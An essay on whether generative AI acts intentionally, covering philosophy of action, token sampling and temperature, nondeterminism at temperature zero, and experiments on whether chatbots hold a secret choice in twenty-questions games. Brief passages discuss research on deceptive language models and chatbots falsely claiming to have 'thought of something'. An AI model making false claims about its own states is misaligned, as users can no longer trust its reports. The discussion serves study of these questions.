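# Does generative AI act intentionally, or is its output only indeterminate?

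## What an intentional action is, and how a generative model produces an output

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. The best-known kind is the large language model, the program inside chatbots such as ChatGPT. It builds a reply from small pieces of text, any of which could have been different, so sending the same request twice usually produces two different replies. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that this variation is only chance, and that a person's letter differs from a machine's because the person writes with a purpose. Others reply that the machine's output is also directed, whether by planning inside the model, by training with rewards, or by a user who steers it.

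Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, finds two camps in the literature. Sceptics treat talk of AI doing things as a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains. Believers take it for granted that artificial systems act; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines the field as the study of agents that perceive and act. Wong complains that nobody has systematically discussed whether an artificial system can act and, if so, how. Such a discussion requires some philosophy of action and knowledge of how the models work.

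### Raising an arm

A person's arm can go up because she is greeting a friend or because a magnetic pulse to her head has set off the muscles. The two movements might look the same on film, but she raises her arm only in the first case. In 1953, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) cautions that this question suggests one can build an action out of events in which nobody is acting yet, and that a philosopher may prefer to take arm-raising as given and ask only what makes it intentional.

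Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Harry Frankfurt worked out the answers on which much of the later discussion draws.

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it starts from something people ask one another rather than from states inside the agent. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that", or knows of the movement only from having noticed it. It also does not apply to the spasm that sometimes comes with falling asleep. Someone who knocks a cup off the table because a noise startled her can say why it happened, but she gives a cause, not a reason, and Anscombe needed further tests to exclude such cases. "For no particular reason" is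 an acceptable answer, so idle doodling is still intentional. But Anscombe held that if nobody ever had any other answer to give, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man working a pump. If we keep asking why he is moving his arm up and down, the answers are that he is pumping water, that he is filling the tank of a house, and that he is poisoning the people inside, whom he wants dead. Each answer redescribes the same action, and the answers run from means to end. In another version, he knows about the poison but does not care and is only doing his job. Anscombe held that "I didn't care about that" is not the kind of answer that makes the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* disagrees about a similar case, saying that the pumper poisons the household intentionally, as a result he foresees, without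 intending to. Philosophers have not settled how to treat foreseen side effects.

Both sides accept that an action is intentional only under a description. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), gives the case of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally. The question of whether a system acted intentionally is therefore incomplete until a description is specified. A chatbot's reply may be a string of characters, an answer about train times and a falsehood that causes the user to lose a ticket, and it could be intentional under one of these descriptions but not another.

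The man at the pump knows what he is doing without having to watch his arm. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. She compared a shopper who carries a list with a detective who follows the shopper and writes down what goes into the basket. If the list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper has to correct what is in the basket. A practical thought thus sets the standard that the action must meet. Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge intentional action requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the argument from "I didn't realise I was doing that" shows at most that an agent must be partly aware of an intentional action, because people use those words for complete unawareness.

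Davidson asked what makes a particular desire and belief the reason for which someone acts. Suppose that Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. On the account in Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the haircut was his reason because that desire and its matching belief caused him to go. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) sets out Davidson's definition of a "primary reason" as a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property, together with a belief that this action, under this description, has the property. The action is intentional under that description only if such a reason caused it.

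The point applies to machines almost unchanged, because an observer can find a purpose that fits almost any output. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on deception in language models, adopts Davidson's distinction and calls for causal evidence that the objective that observers attribute to a system actually organises its behaviour.

Davidson saw that a desire and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, they must cause it in the right way, and there is no agreed account of what the right way is. One family of proposals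 requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who chose to let go would have moved his hands differently on a stickier rope, whereas the unnerved climber's hands would have loosened just the same.

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt held that a movement is an action when the person guides it as it occurs. He concluded that the causal theory is wrong to distinguish actions by what comes before the movement. His example is a driver whose car coasts downhill. The driver likes the speed and direction and never intervenes, but the car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively.

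Frankfurt does not count every guided movement as an action. He calls behaviour purposive when some mechanism is ready to compensate for anything that would push it off course. A pupil widening as the light fades is purposive in this sense, but the mechanism widens it, not the person. A movement is an action only if the agent guides it. Frankfurt thought that spiders can do this. The contrast between a spider crossing its web and being dragged across it is the same as the one with the human arm, so it cannot depend on reasoning or any other faculty that spiders lack. His standard is therefore easier for a machine to meet than Anscombe's, but it still needs an account of when a mechanism's guidance counts as the agent's. Di Nucci, who defends the approach, grants that it needs an argument that guidance is sufficient for agency as well as necessary.

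Nobody doubts that healthy adults are agents, so philosophers can go straight to asking which of their movements are actions. Wong points out that this approach fails for artificial systems. The first question is whether the system is an agent at all, because a system that cannot act has no actions to pick out. But deciding whether it is an agent also requires some idea of what its actions would look like, so in practice philosophers have to investigate the two questions together.

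### Intention and intentionality

On what is roughly common ground between Anscombe and Davidson, an intentional action is something an agent does for a reason, under a description the agent could give of it. An intention is a state or plan directed at doing something. A person can have one without having taken any step, like a reviewer who means to write about a book and has not yet opened it. (Some of Anscombe's followers deny that an intention is a mental state. They regard it as an action already under way, however faintly.)

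Intentionality is different from intention. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Sentences, pictures and maps have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin for aiming or stretching towards, and warns against confusing it with intention. Intentions play a special part in bringing about actions, but beliefs, hopes and hatreds have intentionality just as much as intentions do. For example, someone can hold a belief about London, such as that it is crowded, without intending to do anything.

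Philosophers commonly distinguish intrinsic (or original) intentionality, which a state has for the system itself, from derived intentionality, which designers or interpreters give it. Dennett and Haugeland explain the derived kind with an encyclopedia, which is about thousands of things only because people made it for their own use. If the text is loaded into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may feel that somebody is there, but on the usual view the machine is still a tool and its answers have meaning only through its users' practices.

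Their other example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and a worthless metal disc sometimes puts it into the same state by mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama, a local coin struck from the same stock also triggers that state. There the Panamanian coin is the right one, and accepting an American quarter counts as the error. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state is now about a different coin because the people around the machine have a different purpose for it.

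Dennett himself does not accept that human minds are different in kind; in other work he attacked original intentionality as a myth. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion fails to show this for the contents of thoughts. The dispute matters for machines because an intention is always an intention to do something, so it has to be about what it aims at. A system with no intrinsic intentionality could therefore have only derived intentions, and Keshet, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), can use this lack as a premise against the moral responsibility of language models. But even if some state inside a model really is about chess positions, it does not follow that the model intends to win.

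### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the cycle: the model takes the text so far, predicts the next token, adds that token to the text and begins again. At each turn the network computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, which *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives in full, converts the scores into probabilities:

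pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the probability of one token therefore depends on the scores of all the others. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw of the next token is.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three tokens, "cat", "ball" and "car". If their scores are 2, 1 and 0 (the paper uses 0.1 for the last), the exponentials at T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, the formula doubles each score before taking the exponential, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.87.

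| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| ball | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| car | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Changing the temperature T changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. A token that scores one point higher than another is 1.6 times as likely to be chosen at T = 2, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 7.4 times at T = 0.5.

The next step is sampling, a random draw. The computer generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. At T = 1, "cat" covers 0 to 0.67, "ball" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "car" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.80 produces "ball". At T = 0.5, "cat" covers 0 to 0.87, so the same draw produces "cat". The number is only pseudo-random, because a deterministic procedure computes it from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of numbers. A developer can also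 skip the draw and always take the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding and treat as temperature zero.

Small chances of picking a less probable token add up over a long reply. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, the model would pick it every time in a hundred-token reply only about once in 38,000 runs. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so one early departure can change the rest of the reply.

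The scores come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through a huge body of existing text and adjusts the network's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Reward training usually follows, using reinforcement learning to make the model's own outputs more likely when they receive a high reward. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains.

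### Three senses of indeterminacy

To call an output indeterminate is to say that more than one was possible, and people say this with different things in mind.

People who call a model's output indeterminate may mean that the model's tokens are chosen partly by chance. Given the text so far, several tokens have a probability above zero, and a random number determines which one is chosen. An engineer can increase this kind of indeterminacy by raising the temperature or remove it by using greedy decoding. It also depends on what one holds fixed. If one fixes the random seed as well as the text, only one output is possible, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs on real hardware.

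They may instead mean that the user cannot predict the output, which is a fact about the user's knowledge. A model under greedy decoding makes no random draw, but its output can still surprise everyone because nobody can do its billions of multiplications in their head. In the toy example at T = 0.5, the model does make a random draw, but a user who guesses "cat" will be right about seven times in eight.

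In the philosophically interesting sense, an output is indeterminate if there was no fact about which output the system was going to give. When a woman has decided to refuse an invitation, her intention makes it true, before she speaks, that she is going to refuse. If the seed was already in place before the model produced "ball", the state of the whole computer settled that "ball" would come. But the seed was a number with no connection to balls or dogs, and the network itself provided only uneven odds. The question is therefore whether any state of the model that bears on the content of the reply had settled the output in advance. The formula doesn't determine this, because it describes a single step and is compatible both with a network that represents nothing beyond the next token and with one whose scores already reflect a word ten tokens ahead. Only evidence about the inside of the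 network can distinguish these cases.

A choice made partly by chance can still have a purpose. To explain Michael Bratman's theory of planning, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a traveller who finds holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally desirable. The traveller's judgment doesn't decide between them, but forming an intention to go to one does. If the traveller tossed a coin instead and it picked Daytona Beach, going there would still be an intentional action. The question "Why?" would have an obvious answer, because the traveller already wanted a holiday before the toss. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* makes the corresponding point about language models, that sampling affects which response appears but does not supply an objective.

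Variety in a model's outputs is weak evidence of agency. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) proposes that generative systems have a "structural agency", less than a human creator's and more than a thermostat's, partly because the same prompt can yield different outputs. But adding a random element to a thermostat would make its output vary too. The paper's better ground is that the outputs are coherent and fit their context, which is equally true of a model that generates them without random sampling.

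### Four questions

One output might be selected over another because of the random number, the scores, the training that shaped the scores, the wording of the prompt, or a person who threw away ninety other results. Davidson's barber shows why finding a purpose that the output would serve is not enough, since that purpose must also be part of why the output was selected. An output has directedness if something produced or selected it because of what it would bring about. Directedness is weaker than intention because it does not require the system to have a plan.

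Some philosophers who reject Davidson's appeal to causes distinguish the reasons a person acted on from those that made no difference by asking whether the person would have acted differently if the consequences had been different. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have left it on the plate had it been unhealthy, and eaten it had it been bland, then health was her reason. We can try the same test on a model by changing what a reply would lead to while keeping the rest of the situation the same. The change has to reach the model through its input text or its training. Otherwise, we can't conclude anything if the output stays the same.

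A mild version of Anscombe's requirement is that the system must have some grasp of what it was doing, which leaves room for disagreement about how much knowledge is necessary. A fluent explanation after the event does not meet this requirement. In Anscombe's example, a detective follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. The detective's list may match the basket exactly, but it records only what he observed. A model that rereads its earlier words and explains them may also be describing them as an observer would. To meet the requirement, there would have to be some sign that the explanation draws on whatever produced the output.

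The coin machine has a function, and its errors are errors, only in relation to the people who build and use it. With language models, it is harder to tell whose purpose the output serves because it looks so much like the output of someone with aims. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* treats this as a problem of identification, since the same behaviour is consistent with an objective that comes entirely from outside the model, through its training and the prompt. According to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour rules this explanation out.

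## One prompt run many times: is sampling a kind of choosing?

If someone asks a chatbot the same question ten times, the answers will usually differ in wording, and some may contradict each other. A person who answered like that might be deciding afresh each time, or might be guessing. For a language model, random sampling is the more obvious explanation, but it isn't the whole explanation, because the answers often still vary at temperature zero, where there is no random draw.

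### Variation at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each set ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, then counted the questions on which all ten replies had exactly the same text and those on which all ten gave the same answer. For example, "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" are different texts but the same answer. The table gives some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o when the prompt included a few solved examples.

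| Questions | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this path end where it started? | 46% | 99.6% |
| Put three objects in order | 37% | 99.6% |
| European history | 9% | 81% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50% |

Judging by the published scores, GPT-4o got 44 of the 100 mathematics questions right in some runs and wrong in others. All the models varied more when their replies were longer. Atil and colleagues warn that they extracted the answers with hard-coded rules, so the exact figures might differ in another set-up.

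The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) provides a little evidence about a later model, GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. In three runs on the same task, its success rate was close to 96% each time. For 33 of the 43 software requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases in every run, though not necessarily the same test cases.

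The variation at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers store the numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits. If a computer kept only three, it would round the sum of 1230 and 23.4 from 1253.4 to 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

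These examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The paper attributes the changing order to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Engineers had commonly blamed graphics chips, whose many cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, but multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip gives results that are identical to the last digit. Given the complete set of requests, the server always computes the same thing. An individual user sees variation because she doesn't know or control what everyone else is asking.

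The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can reverse the order of the top two tokens when their scores are almost equal. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the top token is "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, after which the two texts can diverge. According to the blog post *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, when Thinking Machines Lab ran a single prompt a thousand times, all the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and 8 another.

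Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, or by storing more digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested twelve combinations of chips and batch sizes and found that results were almost perfectly repeatable with 32-bit numbers but unstable with one common 16-bit format. Atil and colleagues found no variation in the output of a small Llama model when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations.

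### What a fixed seed leaves of the alternatives

Random sampling at higher temperatures is just as repeatable if the arithmetic and the seed stay the same. *Heads or Tails* (2025) points out that the draw involves no chance once someone has supplied the random numbers. Repeating an AI agent's run would also require fixing its memory, its tools, and the contents of the files and web pages it reads, because its later steps depend on them. *The Token Not Taken* notes that a single different token can change which tool the agent uses, and so everything it does afterwards.

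Even with the same prompt and seed, a model that wrote "eggs" could have written "butter" if the server had been busier and the two words' scores were close enough. If the server's traffic were also the same, the model could not have written "butter".

This alone doesn't distinguish the model from a person. If earlier causes determine everything people do, a woman who declined an invitation could not have accepted it with everything exactly as it was. Compatibilists think she may still have declined freely, since she would have accepted if she had liked the host better or had a free evening. The more telling difference is that getting a different answer from her requires a change in her reasons for or against going. When one prompt gives two replies, only the random numbers and the server traffic differ, and neither is a reason to prefer butter to eggs.

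The draw also takes place outside the network, which provides the odds for separate software to draw from. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make a random choice themselves when a task specifies the odds. To imitate a fair coin, for example, a network would have to give "heads" and "tails" equal probabilities. The paper found that the models were bad at sampling from a specified distribution, although powerful ones could convert a random seed into the right distribution if someone supplied it. The odds a network provides may therefore not be the ones the task requires, and the random draw doesn't look like a skill that the model exercises in selecting its replies.

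### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion, published *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. He argues from four premises that systems built like today's language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". We blame a liar because the lie expresses a commitment to a course of action, which the liar can defend or repudiate. We don't blame someone who injures another person during an epileptic seizure.
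2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, which means taking one's actions as one's own. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands for herself what she is committed to, and can recognise that she has failed.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility. Keshet understands free will as acting for reasons and having control over what one does, and he says explicitly that it does not depend on indeterminism.
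4. Transformer-based systems, the family to which most language models belong, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action.

Only the fourth premise is specific to machines, since the first three concern agents in general. Keshet supports it partly with two older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols according to formal rules is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own, and must be connected to the world through perception. Keshet thinks that processing images and sound as well does not help models much, because studies suggest that text still dominates what they produce. On self-attribution, he finds that these systems have no unified point of view from which they could endorse or disown an output.

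Keshet denies that a model chooses among alternatives when sampling produces different outputs from the same prompt, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He takes the same view of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps or generate several candidate answers before producing a final one. They select by likelihood, agreement among the candidates or an external score, none of which he counts as recognising a reason.

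Keshet is right about randomness, but this adds very little support to his conclusion. If an engineer switched sampling off and made the arithmetic deterministic, so that the model always gave the same reply to a given prompt, Keshet's case against its moral responsibility would be exactly as strong. And if a model did have commitments, sampling would not obviously remove them, just as tossing a coin between two resorts does not remove a traveller's wish for a holiday. The argument about sampling shows that varied outputs are a bad reason to believe in machine agency, but the case against machine agency depends on the claims about intentionality and self-attribution.

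Those claims are harder to establish than the paper suggests. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and he takes no position on what that basis is. Describing how a model computes probabilities and draws tokens therefore doesn't show that it lacks intentionality, since a description of neurons firing would make human intentionality look equally absent. He needs a reason why this mechanism can't have it. Searle and Harnad offer reasons, but many philosophers reject them. Keshet's account of the mechanism is also incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in training, but it does in reward training.

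In an appendix, Keshet answers an objection based on Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A follower of Dennett might say that if this strategy works well enough, the system is an agent. Keshet replies that the strategy's success shows how we model the system, and that the beliefs might still mean nothing to the system itself. This reply would probably not have persuaded Dennett, who regarded intrinsic intentionality as a myth even in people.

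Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, so any system with the right organisation has them, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that two systems can match in their inputs and outputs without both having states that are meaningful to them. This is a good answer to someone who cares only about behaviour, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Keshet asserts, without arguing for it, that this organisation is not enough without intrinsic significance.

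Keshet's reply to compatibilism is more promising because it makes a testable claim. He agrees with compatibilists that free actions may have ordinary causes, as long as the agent responds to reasons, but says that statistical correlations rather than reasons govern a model's behaviour. But a mechanism that learned from statistics might also respond to reasons, changing its output when the reasons change and keeping it the same when something irrelevant changes. He would presumably say that this falls short of recognising reasons as reasons, which would return the dispute to intrinsic intentionality.

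Keshet's conclusion is also about moral responsibility, which requires more than intentional action. A dog can fetch a stick intentionally, though people hold it morally responsible for very little. So a lack of moral responsibility would not by itself show that models never act intentionally. If they lack intrinsic intentionality, however, that would also count against their having intentions of their own.

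### Chance in theories of free will

Keshet's remark about authorship resembles the luck objection, an old argument against libertarianism about free will. Libertarians hold that someone who acts freely could have done something else even with everything before her decision exactly the same. The objection is that such a difference would only be luck. Peter van Inwagen gave a version of it in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000). Alice hesitates between lying and telling the truth, and tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its state just before her decision and lets it run again, many times over. If nothing determined her decision, she will lie in some replays and not in others, and the proportions will gradually settle down. Someone watching would find it hard to avoid concluding that what she did on any one occasion was a matter of chance.

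A thousand runs of one prompt look much like a thousand replays of Alice, but each run restores only the prompt and the network. A full replay would also restore the seed and the server's traffic, and would produce the same reply every time. A company could change this by taking its random numbers from radioactive decay, which most physicists regard as truly random. Replays would then differ, but no user could tell from the replies that the generator had changed. It would be strange if this change affected whether the model was an agent.

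The libertarian Robert Kane tries, in reply, to preserve a role for chance. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Even if it is undetermined which she does, she will act for a reason she already had and will regard the action as her own. Critics doubt that this gives her enough control. If Kane is right, though, his reply works because she has reasons for both options before chance plays a part, so it would support calling a language model's sampling a kind of choosing only if the model had reasons too.

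Another approach places chance earlier in the decision. In "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want", an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett described decisions as having two stages. A partly random process brings considerations to mind, then the agent rejects some as irrelevant and reasons from the rest to a decision. Someone deciding whether to accept a job might or might not happen to think of the long winters there, but she uses her own judgment to weigh whatever comes to mind. Dennett, himself a compatibilist, offered the model on the libertarians' behalf.

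When a language model produces a single token, it reverses the order of Dennett's model, since the network evaluates all the candidates before one is picked by chance. A longer reply can come closer to Dennett's model, because the language model may develop an approach that it began by chance, or drop it a few sentences later. Systems that generate several answers and keep one come closer still, but much depends on how they choose it. A program that returns the most frequent answer is only counting. If the language model itself compares the answers, the process looks more like judgment, but whether it is judgment is the original question. Dennett's model allows for chance in the decisions of an agent that can judge, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which systems can.

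### List's conditions for free will

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will, which he thinks we should consider instead of asking whether a system's algorithms are indeterministic or its behaviour unpredictable. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative possibilities. And it must have causal control, so that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of his arm if he would not have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances. He thinks predictability is no obstacle to free will, since his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink and the choice is still his.

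The second condition seems to rule out any system that runs on deterministic algorithms. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one continuation, while a coarser description of what the system represents and aims at leaves several open. He argues that the coarser level is the one relevant to free will. On this view, a fixed seed does not remove a model's alternatives, because the seed belongs to the finer description.

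That alone would be too generous, because a coin in the air also has two possible results if we describe it coarsely enough. List avoids this by counting alternatives only if we have good explanatory reasons to regard the system as an agent that chooses between them. He denies free will to a chess computer because, although we can describe it as considering every legal move and choosing the best, we can explain it just as well as a rule that assigns a next position to each position. In a version from late 2024, List required that describing the system as a choosing agent be "explanatorily indispensable". By March 2025, he required only that this description explain more than its rivals. The weaker test is easier to pass for language models, whose computations are too complicated for anyone to follow in detail.

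List's approach also avoids Keshet's objection to the intentional stance. List can treat the success of an interpretation as evidence that a system is an agent, without saying that it makes the system one, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. A critic would have to offer a better explanation of the same behaviour, not just point out that explaining something and having a mind are different.

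The condition of causal control helps describe repeated runs more precisely. On the questions about paths, GPT-4o almost always gave the same answer in all ten runs, but it used the same words in fewer than half of the cases. Differences in rounding changed the wording but usually not the answer. If some state of the model represented the path as returning to its start, that state could have controlled the answer without controlling the exact words. This fits the point that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others. On half of the mathematics questions, the answer changed between runs, so no state that stayed the same through all ten can have determined it. A stable answer does not show that a controlling state exists, because training may have made one answer so probable that differences in rounding could not change it.

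### Novelty without randomness or purpose

The philosopher Fazi (2024) thinks indeterminacy in computers matters a great deal, but not because of sampling. *Machines That Create* revisits her earlier argument that all computation can produce something genuinely new. She says most discussions of generative AI attribute its openness to chance, noise or the variety of the data. She distinguishes these external sources from an indeterminacy internal to computation, which she explicitly says is not randomness or unpredictability. She finds it in two results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

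It isn't clear how far these results apply to a single reply from a chatbot. Turing's result concerns all possible programs, while a reply with a maximum length is a finite computation that always ends, and anyone with the hardware can run it to get the result. But Fazi's claim is about what computation is, and she thinks we should ask what creation is before asking whether a machine creates as people do. Her account doesn't require a creator with an intention. On her view, even a payroll program creates something new whenever it runs, so we can't use novelty in her sense to identify which systems act with a purpose.

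### Picking a tin of soup

None of these views implies that randomness can turn a process into an agent. Whether randomness can prevent something from being an intentional action is a separate question. One might argue that it can, because if only a random number explains why the reply contained "butter" and not "eggs", the model had no reason to write "butter" and so did not write it intentionally.

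Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's article "Picking and Choosing" (1977) suggests why this is too quick. A shopper who wants a tin of tomato soup finds a shelf of identical ones and has no reason to take one over another. In their terminology she picks a tin rather than chooses it, because choosing requires a preference, whereas people pick when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have one than none. Something presumably explains why her hand went to this tin, perhaps the angle of her arm, but that is no more a reason than the load on a server is. Even so, she takes the tin intentionally. If asked why she was taking it, she could say that she wanted soup, and if asked why that one, "no particular reason" would be a good answer.

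So an agent can act intentionally without a reason for selecting one option over another. Sampling resembles picking most closely when the leading tokens would do equally well, as with two synonyms. The resemblance is weaker when some tokens are worse than others. A shopper who wants soup doesn't take home something else once in every eleven visits, but a sampler will take a token with a probability of 0.09 about that often, even if it spoils the sentence. On the mathematics questions, some runs gave the right answer and others a wrong one, and these are not interchangeable to anyone who wants the right one. There the model looks more like a student who doesn't know the answer and guesses.

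A guess can still be part of an intentional action. The student has no reason to put B instead of C, but she is answering the question intentionally because she wants to pass the exam. The shopper had likewise come for soup before she reached for any tin. Their picks are intentional because each serves an aim the person already had. A random draw in a language model could play the same part only if the model or its user had a purpose for the reply before the draw. Running the prompt another thousand times would give a better estimate of the odds, but it would not show whether there was such a purpose.

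## A guessing game and a rhyme: does the model settle on a word before it writes it?

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot can play the first role. It says that it has thought of something, answers the questions sensibly and names an object at the end. A chatbot can also write a couplet whose second line rhymes with the first. In both cases, the output is indeterminate in the sense that matters most for intention if no state of the model had settled the object or the rhyme word before the model wrote it. The evidence suggests that the object was usually not settled beforehand, but that in at least one model the rhyme word often was, or nearly so.

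### Thinking of an object

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot does not pick an object at the start of the guessing game and stick to it, "as a human would (or should)". It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones. Any object that fits all the answers so far is still possible, and each new answer eliminates some objects.

They described a check for any chatbot that lets users regenerate its last reply. The player gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. When the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names an entirely different object that fits just as well. This would not happen if it had chosen an object at the start and reported it truthfully.

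The check works because everything the network carries from one turn to the next is computed from the text of the conversation. If two runs have the same text up to the final question, they are in the same state (apart from rounding). That state can't have contained a choice of piano in one run and teapot in the other, so the random draw must have produced the different answers. The state may still have favoured one of them. Someone who picks seven whenever a friend asks for a number has a strong tendency towards seven before she is asked, but she hasn't yet picked it.

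*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares it to a trick that friends once played on the physicist John Wheeler. They agreed not to choose a word, and each could answer as he liked as long as he had in mind some word that fitted every answer so far. Wheeler's friends were acting intentionally, since they were trying to stay consistent and to fool him. So if a player has no fixed object in mind, "I've thought of something" is false and the answers don't come from an intention to describe one particular object, but the player may still have other intentions.

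### Tests of whether models hold a choice in mind

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to test whether a model has picked a secret number without asking what the number is. Suppose a woman plays many games in which she thinks of a number from one to ten, and she picks seven 60% of the time and three 40% of the time. If she is asked one question per game, she will say yes to "Is it seven?" in 60% of the games with that question, yes to "Is it three?" in 40%, and never yes to the others. Whatever her habits, the ten rates of yes add up to 100%, provided she picks before she hears the question and answers honestly.

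Huang and colleagues asked 17 models about each number 200 times. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they answered no almost every time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "no" being the more likely answer to any single guess. Three models had totals close to one, including a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, but this was apparently a coincidence. That version's total was 2.18 when the range was one to three, and 0.08 when it was one to twenty.

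A second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant, and checked whether any object on their list still fitted all the answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a stable object. But when they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of weight, size and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so many of the contradictions must have come from comparing objects incorrectly.

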